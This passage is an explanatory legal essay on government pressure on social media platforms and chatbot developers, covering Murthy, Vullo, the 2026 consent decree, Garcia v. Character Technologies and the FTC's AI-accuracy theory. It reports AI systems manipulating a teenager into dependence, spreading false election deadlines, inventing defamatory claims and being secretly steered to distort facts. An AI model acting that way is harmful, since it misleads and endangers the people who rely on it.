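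Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, thought Hines had shown enough to sue. He relied on a 2019 case in which New York and other states challenged a plan to ask about citizenship on the census. The states would lose money and seats in Congress only if some households failed to reply, so their injury also depended on other people's choices. The Court let them sue because that reaction was predictable. Alito argued that it was just as predictable that Facebook would tighten its rules under pressure from the White House and that the new rules would affect someone like Hines.

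In March 2021, for example, Facebook told the White House that it would remove groups that disproportionately promoted sensational claims about vaccine risks. Later that year it removed two of Hines's groups. Barrett replied that Hines had not drawn several of these connections herself, and that judges should not search a 26,000-page record for a plaintiff's argument. Barrett also thought the census evidence was clearer, because it showed that the citizenship question itself lowered response rates.

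The justices disagreed about who caused Facebook's February 2021 ban on claims that the virus was man-made. Barrett cited that month's expansion of the rules to show that Facebook acted independently, since the company announced it before White House officials began communicating with it. Alito cited a House committee report that attributed the change to tense conversations with the new administration. In the report, a Facebook executive recalled "pressure from the administration and others to do more". The executive's account weakens Barrett's example, but it would not have saved Hines's claim, because her troubles with Facebook began the previous year.

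Alito's best point was that threats do not expire, so platforms go on removing posts under a rule they adopted under pressure, even after officials stop contacting them. Barrett accepted that this might be true of some of the platforms' rules. But under her reasoning, it is very hard to get an injunction against an official who quickly gets a company to change its policy and then stops writing, because there is no longer any pressure for a court to forbid.

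Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, concludes that the ruling made it much harder to challenge hidden censorship. A user whose post disappears sees only the platform's notice, and usually has to sue to find out whether an official wrote to the company. The plaintiffs in Murthy lost even though they had obtained the emails between officials and platforms.

### Where persuasion becomes coercion

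Because the case ended with standing, the law on jawboning still comes mainly from two other decisions.

In 1956 Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from obscene books, but gave it no power to ban or seize anything. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the commission sent notices to a wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, listing publications it considered unsuitable for under-18s, including the novel *Peyton Place*. The notices thanked Silverstein in advance for his cooperation, reminded him that the commission could recommend prosecution, and told him that the police had the list. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what he had done. Silverstein stopped selling the books and returned unsold copies.

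The state argued that it had only given legal advice. The Court disagreed, because people do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution, and Silverstein had testified that he complied to avoid going to court.

The publishers in *Bantam Books* had standing even though the commission sent its notices to their wholesaler, Silverstein. The notices named particular books and Silverstein withdrew them, so the commission had clearly caused the withdrawals. The Court also reasoned that a wholesaler who loses a few titles has little incentive to sue, so if the publishers couldn't, perhaps nobody would. Facebook has similarly little incentive to sue over one user's post, which is worth almost nothing to it, but Jill Hines, a plaintiff in *Murthy*, could not show the same direct link between a notice and a removal.

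The U.S. Supreme Court issued the second decision, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), four weeks before *Murthy*. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance companies in New York, had met executives of Lloyd's of London and raised breaches of insurance law unrelated to the NRA. She allegedly said she would be less interested in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Because the case was at an early stage, the Court had to assume that these allegations were true. All nine justices agreed that, if they were, Vullo had violated the First Amendment.

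An official may criticise a speaker harshly and urge others to do the same, but she may not use the state's power to punish or suppress a view she dislikes, whether directly or through a private company. The test is whether her conduct, in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" meant to punish or suppress speech, and an offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat.

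To apply the test, lower courts usually consider four things:

- the official's wording and tone
- whether she has regulatory power over the company
- whether the company took the message as a threat
- whether the message refers to adverse consequences

None of the four factors settles a case alone. In *Vullo*, the appeals court had used the same factors and found no coercion, partly because it examined the official letters separately from the private meeting. Gorsuch warned in a separate opinion that the factors are only guideposts. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have struggled to draw the line between persuasion and coercion and often must consider all the circumstances.

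Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that a plaintiff must show that the coercion violated someone's freedom of speech. Coercion alone isn't enough, she reasoned, because governments enforce every law by threatening penalties.

### Two messages about the same post

Suppose that the tenants' group in the rent control campaign has posted its false figure of 10,000 evictions on Facebook. An analyst in the city's housing office writes to the company:

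> "This post says landlords evicted 10,000 families last year. The attached court records show 1,900. You may want to check it against your rules. What you do about it is up to you."

A deputy to the state's attorney general, whose office is investigating how Facebook handles personal data, writes a different message:

> "This is the third time we have asked about the tenants' posts. We decide this week how far to take the privacy case. It would help you if the posts were gone by Friday."

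| Factor | The analyst's message | The deputy's message |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Information and a suggestion | A repeated demand with a deadline |
| Power over the company | None | Can take it to court |
| The company's reaction | Moderators check the records and add a label | Lawyers order removal that night, although moderators found no broken rule |
| Adverse consequences | None mentioned | A tougher privacy case |

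The analyst's message is lawful, and would still be lawful if Facebook deleted the post, because the company would have made its own choice. The deputy's message is almost certainly unlawful, even if the privacy investigation is justified. Vullo was also free to pursue real breaches of insurance law, but not to use them as leverage against the NRA's views. The error in the eviction figure doesn't make the deputy's message lawful either, because US law protects many false statements, normally including false claims in political campaigns.

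Small changes make the answer less clear. If the deputy sends the analyst's message word for word, his office could still take the company to court, and Facebook's lawyers would notice who signed the email, but he has asked for nothing in return. If he adds that his office is "considering its options", he has written roughly what Slavitt wrote to Facebook. A court would then ask what else he had said and what the company understood by it.

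Courts have also not settled whether officials can break the law by strongly encouraging a company without threatening it. The Fifth Circuit thought they could, and held the CDC and CISA responsible on that basis. The U.S. Supreme Court expressly declined to say in *Murthy* whether that was the right standard.

### Two readings of the same emails

The Biden administration's lawyers argued that officials had shared information, asked questions and criticised companies for failing to keep their own promises. They said that a president may use his prominence to persuade, and that remarks about antitrust law or Section 230 were too brief and general to be threats. They also argued that the companies were free to refuse requests, and Facebook did refuse some.

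Justice Barrett found that many of the district judge's findings of fact appeared to be clearly wrong. The judge had written, for instance, that Twitter set up a streamlined process for "censorship requests" from the White House. The emails he cited were about an account that impersonated Biden's granddaughter, and Twitter had only told an official about a portal for reporting similar problems.

Alito read the same correspondence as a campaign of threats, in which officials repeated their demands and mentioned what the government could do to the company. He didn't accept that a private email is a use of the president's public platform, since the public couldn't read it. Facebook refused some demands, but a company can do that and still give in to others because it is afraid.

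He also quoted Facebook's internal messages. After Biden's "killing people" remark, one employee wrote that a long quarrel was unwise "given the bigger fish we have to fry with the Administration". One of those larger concerns was a dispute with the European Union over transfers of personal data, which Facebook needed the US government to resolve. The messages show that the company had regulation in mind when it changed its rules, but not that anyone at the White House linked the two subjects.

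The two readings seem to fit different officials. Most of what the CDC and CISA did looks like the housing analyst's email, and even the Fifth Circuit did not accuse them of coercion. The White House's conduct is harder to defend, mainly because Psaki raised antitrust enforcement while calling on platforms to act against misinformation. Facebook had reason to take this as a warning. The government said she meant that antitrust law would protect users from the platforms, but her next sentence was about keeping dangerous misinformation from the public. Still, a press secretary's remark at a briefing is much weaker pressure than a regulator's offer to drop a case, and judges could reasonably disagree about whether it was coercion.

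Mark Zuckerberg wrote to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, on 26 August 2024, two months after the ruling. He said senior officials had "repeatedly pressured" his teams for months in 2021 to censor some COVID-19 content, including humour and satire, and had shown a lot of frustration when Facebook disagreed. He called the pressure wrong and regretted not being more outspoken, according to Fox Business' *Meta CEO admits Biden-Harris admin pressured company to censor Americans*. The Associated Press' *Zuckerberg says White House pressured Facebook over COVID-19 content during pandemic* (2024) reported that the company would push back if it faced such demands again.

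Zuckerberg also wrote that "it was our decision whether or not to take content down" and that Meta owned its decisions, including changes to enforcement that it made "in the wake of this pressure". The Hill quoted his remark that, with hindsight and new information, Meta would not make some of the same choices today. According to apdillon's *Zuckerberg's letter to Jordan*, the White House responded that it had "encouraged responsible actions" during a deadly pandemic.

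Each side can therefore quote the letter. Zuckerberg confirms that the pressure was real and that enforcement changed after it, but he takes responsibility for the result and describes no specific threat. He also had reasons to please Republicans, because he was writing to a leading critic of his company ten weeks before a presidential election. The letter would probably not have changed the ruling, because he described events in 2021 and the plaintiffs needed evidence about the future.

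### The consent decree of March 2026

The Supreme Court's ruling did not end the lawsuit. In November 2024 Doughty allowed the plaintiffs to seek more evidence that they had standing. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and that day signed an executive order that accused the Biden administration of censoring Americans by pressuring platforms, so the government being sued now agreed with the plaintiffs. Two of the doctors, Jay Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff, withdrew from the case to join the government, Bhattacharya as director of the National Institutes of Health and Kulldorff in a post at the health department.

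The parties signed a settlement on 23 March 2026, and Doughty approved it, according to the Free Speech Center at MTSU's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. Under the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree*, three agencies may not threaten social media companies with legal, regulatory or economic punishment to make them remove or demote protected speech. They also may not direct or veto the companies' moderation decisions on their own authority. The order is narrow in several ways:

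- It binds the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA, but not the White House or the FBI.
- It lasts ten years.
- It covers Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube.
- It protects only what the plaintiffs themselves post, including officials and agencies of the two states acting in their official roles.
- It lets the agencies give platforms information and call posts wrong, as long as they don't attach a threat.

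Enforcement is weak too. Only the parties can complain about a breach, and they must first give the agency at least 15 business days to fix it. If the agency doesn't, the court can order it to withdraw the offending statement and can declare the statement void, but can do little more.

Some of the people who negotiated the decree describe it more broadly. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* presents it as a bar on "the federal government". The Missouri Attorney General quotes a sentence under which "the Government" cannot threaten platforms in this way. That sentence comes from a statement of general principles, which the court cannot enforce under the decree. The decree gives no new right to an ordinary Facebook user in Ohio.

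The government also did not admit that the plaintiffs' claims were true. But the Justice Department's (2026) announcement of the settlement included a statement by Attorney General Pamela Bondi that the Biden administration had coerced the companies. The department cited Doughty's finding that officials had probably caused platforms to ban some plaintiffs, but left out that the Supreme Court had reversed the decision upholding his injunction.

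The Volokh Conspiracy's *Trump Administration Agrees to Consent Decree in Missouri v. Biden* (2026) says that the decree seems to follow *Vullo*, and asks whether its ban on "economic" sanctions goes somewhat further. The post discloses that its author is on the advisory board of a group that represented two of the plaintiffs. If *Vullo* already forbids such threats, the decree mainly helps the plaintiffs by letting them return to the court that entered it without having to prove standing from scratch. The Washington Post's editorial board praised the decree as an example that future litigants could cite against the government.

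The decree doesn't name any AI developer and covers only social media posts, so it would not apply if the CDC threatened OpenAI over what ChatGPT tells people about vaccines.

### Could a chatbot user sue?

The First Amendment would apply to that threat, because the rule in *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* does not depend on the kind of company an official pressures. OpenAI could sue, but a developer that needs government contracts or favourable rules may prefer to comply, for the same reasons as Silverstein and Facebook. Its users would find it even harder to bring a case than Hines did.

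Suppose a state official privately tells a developer that its chatbot is too favorable to rent control, and a month later its answers become less favorable. A tenant who uses the chatbot would have no deleted post or company notice to alert her to the change. If she suspected one anyway, the developer could attribute it to new training data or an effort to reduce political bias. Developers have published goals of that kind for years. Most of the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lost because they could not show that government pressure caused the platforms' decisions, and the tenant would find that even harder to show.

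She would probably also have to argue that she has a right to receive the earlier answers, which is close to the theory that Barrett rejected. A campaigner who uses the model to draft her own leaflets has a somewhat better claim because the change affects what she can say, although she could still write them without the model.

Delay would also hurt her. Once a developer has trained a model to behave differently, the official doesn't need to write again, and an order against further pressure wouldn't undo the change.

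Repeated public testing could help a plaintiff prove the order of events. Hines could not give dates for some of Facebook's fact checks, so the Court couldn't tell whether they came before or after the CDC's messages. A tenant with dated records like those of Dai and colleagues could show when the model's answers on rent control changed. She would still need the official's message, which she is unlikely to see unless a court orders its release or the developer routinely publishes such requests.

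## Moody v. NetChoice and Garcia v. Character Technologies: whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

An official who threatens a developer over its chatbot's answers violates the First Amendment only if those answers are someone's protected speech. When officials press Facebook to delete a post, the speech is clearly the user's. Since Moody v. NetChoice in 2024, Facebook has also had a good claim that its choice of posts is its own speech. A chatbot's answer has no obvious speaker, and courts have barely begun to consider who the speaker might be.

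### What the Supreme Court said about feeds

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large platforms from suppressing views, mainly conservative ones. The Texas law barred platforms from removing, demoting or labelling a post because of its viewpoint. The state's lawyer said a platform could remove every post about al-Qaeda, but could not remove only the posts that praised it. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws. One federal appeals court kept most of the Florida law on hold, while another sided with Texas and ruled that moderation is not speech.

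The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the Texas court's view in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion relied on older cases about people who select other people's messages. Florida had ordered newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised, and Massachusetts had ordered parade organisers to admit a gay-pride group. The Court ruled against both states because choosing what to include is itself expression. Kagan reasoned that Facebook's main feed is similar because the platform decides which users' posts to show and how prominently. It doesn't matter that Facebook leaves most posts up, or that nobody thinks it agrees with them.

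Texas said it wanted a better balance of views. Kagan answered that a state may not alter private speech to get the balance it prefers, even when the speaker is powerful or unfair. So if Texas believed that Facebook was burying landlords' posts about rent control, it could not order Facebook to promote them to correct the balance. States can regulate for other purposes. The Court had earlier upheld a rule that made cable companies carry local television stations, because it was meant to keep those stations in business, not to balance opinions.

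However, the Court didn't strike down either law. NetChoice had attacked the laws as a whole, so it had to show that they were unconstitutional in a substantial share of the situations they covered. The lower courts had looked almost entirely at the main feeds, so the justices sent both cases back. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the majority's discussion of feeds was therefore unnecessary to the result. But five justices joined that discussion in full, so lower courts are unlikely to ignore it.

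The majority also did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do, without applying the platform's own standards. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, by the privacy group EPIC, therefore reads the ruling as protecting platforms only when they enforce their content rules. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that if people decide to remove posts that favour a candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their choice. She asked, but did not decide, whether any human being has chosen to exclude a view when people tell a language model to remove whatever is "hateful" and let it work out what that means.

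Barrett was discussing a model that removes posts, but her question is also useful for a model that writes. OpenAI can point to rules about political answers that people wrote and used in training. A developer that only rewarded answers users liked would look more like the feeds that the majority declined to address, though most real models are trained in both ways.

### Section 230 and text that a model writes

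Platforms have a second protection, Section 230, which rests on the opposite idea that someone else supplied the content. It therefore doesn't cover content that the platform itself is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing.

Suppose the tenants' group falsely posts on Facebook that Harbour Homes, a local landlord, forged eviction notices. Harbour Homes can sue the group for defamation, but Section 230 will normally defeat a claim against Facebook. Now suppose a renter asks a chatbot about Harbour Homes and the model invents the forgery. The renter only asked a question, and no website had made the accusation, so it is hard to see who but the developer could count as its source.

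Other answers are less clear. If the tenants' group made the accusation on its website and the chatbot quotes it with a link, the chatbot is acting much like a search engine. But if it paraphrases the page and changes "may have forged" to "forged", the chatbot has added the damaging claim itself. A developer could still argue that models only recombine what other people wrote. At a hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch assumed that Section 230 would not cover poetry and polemics written by AI, but the Court decided that case without ruling on whether the law protects AI output, and the question remains largely untested in American courts.

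The Regional Court of Munich faced a similar question when it ordered Google to stop its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, from linking two publishers to scams. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims In Its AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the model had confused the publishers with other companies and made connections that none of the linked pages contained. The court treated the summary as Google's own content, unlike a list of search results. German law has no bearing on Section 230, but an American judge would have to draw the same distinction.

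A developer can still win a lawsuit without Section 230 immunity. In May 2025 a Georgia state court rejected a radio host's defamation suit over a false statement by ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors and the journalist who received the statement had not believed it. But winning this way means arguing the facts, which takes longer and costs more than relying on immunity.

The platforms' own protection has also weakened. In August 2024, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a mother sue TikTok over a dangerous video the platform had recommended to her daughter. The judges reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own expression, as *Moody* suggests, they are not information provided by someone else. Two years later, in a case against Meta, another appeals court ruled that a platform cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection.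 Cope (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services of every size will find it harder to end such suits early.

Facebook can host a harsh post about a candidate at little legal risk, but a developer whose model writes the same attack might have to defend every factual claim in it. The developer's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer refusals and vague answers about named people. Users who get these responses may suspect political bias when the cause is fear of a lawsuit.

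### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling on whether chatbot output is speech comes from a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. In April 2023 he began using Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters, and he spoke mostly to ones based on *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother's complaint, he became addicted to the app, withdrew from his family and believed he was in love with one of the characters. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after that character urged him to "come home".

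His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Her complaint is about manipulation, though the case had nothing to do with politics. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a Senate subcommittee that the company had designed its chatbots to seem human, win children's trust and replace real relationships.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway, who had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, denied most of their request. She did allow the defendants to rely on their users' right to receive the output, comparing them to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to defend the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. She noted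 that the chatbot itself is not a person and has no rights.

But the defendants also had to show that the output was speech. They compared the characters to video game characters and to people on social media, both of which the First Amendment protects. Conway wrote that they had not explained *how* a chatbot resembles these things, or "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She cited Barrett's question about AI moderation and said she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

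She also allowed the product liability claims to proceed in part. She treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to the order as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and the characters' imitation of human habits, such as stuttering.

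Conway declined to decide whether chatbots have free speech protection before seeing evidence, though people often describe this as a ruling that they have none. Her use of Barrett's opinion is open to criticism, since Barrett had asked about a different use of AI and said the answers might favour the companies. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that the ruling is wrong.

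Two briefs from civil liberties groups, Center for Democracy & Technology and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) and FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), supported an immediate appeal. Instead, the parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had settled, and it closed the case, according to a later order in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2026). AP reported that the companies also agreed to settle with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that court documents did not disclose the terms. Conway's ruling remains one trial judge's provisional view, which no other court has to follow.

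Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported in July 2026 that courts had still given no definitive guidance on the question. The next answer may come from a suit in which a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she disputes OpenAI's First Amendment defence. OpenAI also says it could not have known what he planned.

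### The developer's speech

FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech* compares the engineers who build a model to writers and film directors. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, because developers choose the training material, write rules for good answers and reward the model for following them. Developers do not write the answers themselves, but *Moody* protects the selection of other people's speech, such as a newspaper editor's choice of readers' letters. A developer arguably shapes its chatbot's answers more than Facebook shapes its feed.

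Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, supports this view by arguing that the alternative is a government that decides which answers AI may give. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, also concludes that current doctrine protects AI output, but regrets it. Mei argues that the Supreme Court has moved since the 1970s from protecting the free flow of information to protecting editorial control, and that this shift now threatens laws meant to protect democracy.

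A chatbot's answers are hard to treat as its developer's speech because no editor reads them before they go out. A model may write one essay for rent control and another against it, and its developer would not want to claim either as its own view. The defendants in *Garcia* didn't try to claim their chatbot's answers as their own speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that if they were not claiming to be the publishers, their role under the First Amendment was unclear. They may have had a good reason, since a company that calls an answer its own speech in one case will struggle to blame someone else for it in the next.

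### The user's right to read and write

Another argument doesn't depend on identifying an author. Conway quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech," not speakers. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the people who wanted to read the material, whether or not the foreign publishers had any. By the same logic, a renter could have a right to read a chatbot's case for rent control even if it has no identifiable author. Reason accordingly calls it a red herring to ask whether model output is speech.

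The argument is even stronger for a tenant who asks for an opinion piece, edits it and signs it, because the piece is then her speech and the model is a tool like a word processor.

However, users' rights don't help the developer much if a state orders the model to write *more*, because users lose nothing they wanted to read.

### A product

Garcia's lawyers argued that speech needs a speaker who means something. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* quotes their claim that language models "have no intentions in the sense that humans do". TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, told the court that a model generates text through statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. Judge Conway agreed with the defendants that courts developed the intent test for conduct, such as burning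 a flag, but still thought words must express something to count as speech.

This argument would go too far if courts accepted it in full. FIRE warns that officials could then dictate a chatbot's answers. For the product claims, Conway used a narrower version that separates the app's design from the ideas in its answers. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas in books and games as defective products, so a voter could not sue because a chatbot's essay persuaded him to oppose rent control. He might have a case if the app had posed as a human friend for months to make him dependent on it. This distinction is fairly close to the ordinary one between persuasion and manipulation.

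### What each view means for a ban on partisan appeals

Under all three views, a developer may forbid its model to write partisan appeals, including any for or against the rent control measure. The views lead to different results only once a state passes a law.

| View of the output | State orders the model to write partisan appeals | State forbids the model to write them |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's speech | Probably unconstitutional, as in *Moody* | Probably unconstitutional, because it suppresses political speech |
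| Protected for the user's sake | More likely to survive, since users gain text | Probably unconstitutional, since users lose text they want to read or publish |
| A product and not speech | Probably allowed, like other rules on design | Easier to defend, but still doubtful where people use the model to write their own speech |

The last cell is based on a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Ink is a product, but a state can burden speech by restricting what people use to produce it. A law against using AI to write political leaflets would raise the same problem even if a model's raw output were not speech.

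No single view fits everything a chatbot does, so a court that applied one to all chatbots would probably get some cases wrong. An unrequested argument for rent control looks most like the developer's speech, while the opinion piece the tenant signed is her own speech. The product view works best for features that foster dependence.

### Which protections carry over

A developer, like Facebook, is free to set its own rules because the First Amendment restricts only governments. People also keep their speech rights in what they publish with a model's help.

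It is uncertain whether a developer can resist a state order requiring its model to take more positions, or different ones. *Moody* helps most if the developer can show that people wrote the rules behind the answer and trained the model to follow them. Developers therefore have a legal reason to publish detailed specifications, although the same documents make it harder to disown what the model writes. The product theory is also unsettled, and an appeals court could accept, narrow or reject Conway's distinction.

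Section 230 probably doesn't protect developers from liability for statements their models compose, though it may still cover passages a chatbot quotes from other people. For years, platforms could treat the feed as their own expression and the posts in it as someone else's. A developer will find it much harder to make both claims about a chatbot's answer, because the choice of what to say can't be separated from the words the chatbot produces.

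## Government pressure on chatbot makers since 2024

Democratic and Republican officials in the US began pressing AI developers about their chatbots' answers to political questions before any court had settled whose speech those answers are. Some officials only asked for a link to an official website, while others raised the possibility of a lawsuit or made neutrality a condition of federal contracts.

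### Grok and the ballot deadlines

On 21 July 2024 Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race. Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, then falsely told users that ballot deadlines had already passed in nine states, which would have kept Kamala Harris off the ballot there. Users shared Grok's answer widely, and X took ten days to correct it.

On 5 August the secretaries of state of Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington, four Democrats and a Republican, sent Musk an open letter. These officials oversee elections but don't regulate chatbots. They asked him to have Grok send people with election questions to CanIVote.org, a website their national association runs. Later that month X began showing a link to Vote.gov, a federal website, with Grok's answers about elections.

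The five officials' letter to X can hardly be called coercion. They threatened nothing, and X chose a different website from the one they wanted. They were also correcting a factual error on a subject where they are the authority. A complaint from the same officials that Grok was unfair to Harris would have deserved much more suspicion, however politely worded.

### Jim Jordan's letters and Andrew Bailey's

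On 13 March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration to find out whether it had pressed them to "censor lawful speech" in AI products. The letters were requests that a company could legally decline, although Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reports that he subpoenaed the companies. If a company had declined, Jordan could have issued a subpoena, as he had done with social media companies.

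Jordan asked for documents and did not tell anyone to change a chatbot's answers. But an inquiry into past pressure can itself put pressure on companies, because employees who expect a hostile committee to read their emails may avoid decisions that would look bad there. According to Platformer, Jordan's usual method is to obtain internal messages, use them to embarrass a company and then demand different policies.

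In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, complained to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about how chatbots had ranked presidents. A conservative website had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism", and some put Trump last. Bailey wrote that this might be a deceptive business practice, because the companies presented their chatbots as sources of undistorted fact. He wrote to Microsoft even though its chatbot, Copilot, had declined to rank anyone.

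Bailey also demanded all documents about suppressing or down-ranking any input "to produce a deliberately curated response". Every developer curates what its models learn from, so full compliance could have required a company to hand over most of its records on how it built its model.

Kazaryan and Haek, of the Future of Free Speech, point out that Bailey seemed to be doing what Missouri had condemned when it brought *Murthy*. He could answer that he was enforcing a consumer law rather than making an informal request. But a deception claim needs a misleading statement of fact. The chatbot gave a judgement, as the user had asked, and there is no agreed measure of how antisemitic a president was.

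Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that Bailey may enforce consumer law but may not threaten companies with it to change how a chatbot ranks Trump. None of the four companies made that argument in public. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment to Platformer or did not reply. Bailey left that September to become co-deputy director of the FBI.

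### The order on "woke AI" in federal purchasing

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions accurately and admits uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that the developer has not deliberately built partisan or ideological judgements into the model, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the developer broke these terms, the developer must pay for removing the system.

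The rule in Trump's order applies to any slant, but all the examples were of left-leaning bias. Trump singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of models, and complained that one model, apparently Gemini, had changed the race of America's founders. Developers reading the order could tell which kind of bias the administration was likely to look for.

The White House budget office followed with guidance in December 2025. Agencies must get basic documents from the developer, such as its usage policy and a description of the model, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. For some purchases, agencies can ask for more, including the results of bias tests. The guidance sets no minimum score for models, and developers can meet much of it by disclosing rules that the largest developers already publish.

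The companies did not resist Trump's order. Within about a month of its signing, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each agreed to supply chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar or less. In the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests of political bias. OpenAI had made objectivity a default in its *Model Spec* months before Trump signed the order, and both companies want customers from both parties, so the order may not have prompted those tests.

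A government has more freedom to shape a chatbot's answers as a customer than as a regulator. If a city's housing office wants an assistant that explains a rent control measure without taking sides, it can put that in the contract, and a developer that dislikes the term can sell to someone else. But officials may not use a contract or grant to control what the recipient says elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy against prostitution, because the condition reached beyond the programme the government was funding. By the same reasoning, an agency can specify how its own copy of ChatGPT answers, but probably can't make OpenAI change the public version as a condition of a contract.

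This line is hard to keep in practice because of how developers build models. A developer could satisfy an agency with a special system prompt and leave the chatbot unchanged for everyone else. But if the developer retrains the underlying model instead, perhaps because one model is cheaper to maintain than two, a condition on federal purchases changes the answers that private users get, even though no official demanded that change.

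### A letter about candidates and their websites

The next request came on 13 May 2026, when Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Perplexity and X (Rep. Lawler's office, 2026). They argued that when tens of millions of people put political questions to one AI system, even a small bias can influence voters in ways no newspaper could. They also worried that chatbots rely on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, where a candidate's opponents work to shape what people read.

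They gave the companies 30 days to answer six questions. Among other things, they asked how the companies check the partisan balance of their training data, whether they would publish any audits of answers about candidates before November, and how quickly they correct a factual error about a candidate after the candidate reports it. They also wanted a written promise not to down-rank official campaign websites, congressional websites and other sources that candidates control.

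A way to report errors would help a candidate whom a chatbot wrongly describes as a convicted criminal and who has little time to repair the damage before the election. But it would also give politicians a private way to change what voters read, and many would report criticism as error. A developer could reduce that risk by letting challengers and ordinary people report errors too, and publishing each request with its outcome.

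The promise about websites is harder to defend. A campaign's site is the best source for what a candidate proposes, which many voters want to know, but a poor source for whether the candidate's claims are true. Suppose a mayoral candidate's site repeats the tenants' group's false figure of 10,000 evictions, when court records show 1,900. A developer that had promised never to down-rank her site might have trouble preferring the court records. The promise would also favour sitting members of Congress, since their challengers don't have congressional websites.

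### The Federal Trade Commission's theory of deception

A year after Bailey's letters, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationwide, made a more careful version of his argument in its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The commission voted 2-0 to release the proposal, which appeared in July with comments due by the end of that month. The commission had no Democratic members because Trump had dismissed both in March 2025.

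The legal basis is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains how the FTC applies this test to chatbots. AI companies have told the public, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to do what the user asks as well as the technology allows, so consumers expect the companies to aim for accurate answers. A company misleads them if it deliberately steers its model towards another goal that they did not request and would not expect.

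The FTC gives the example of a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC argues that such steering matters by citing data suggesting that, more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them.

Under this theory, ordinary mistakes don't count as deception unless the company misrepresents how often they happen. The FTC also doesn't object to a model that balances accuracy against brevity or clarity, or that writes fiction when asked. The FTC would call it deception if a developer trained a chatbot, without disclosing it, to exaggerate evictions so that people would support rent control, but not if the chatbot invented an eviction figure because it was unreliable.

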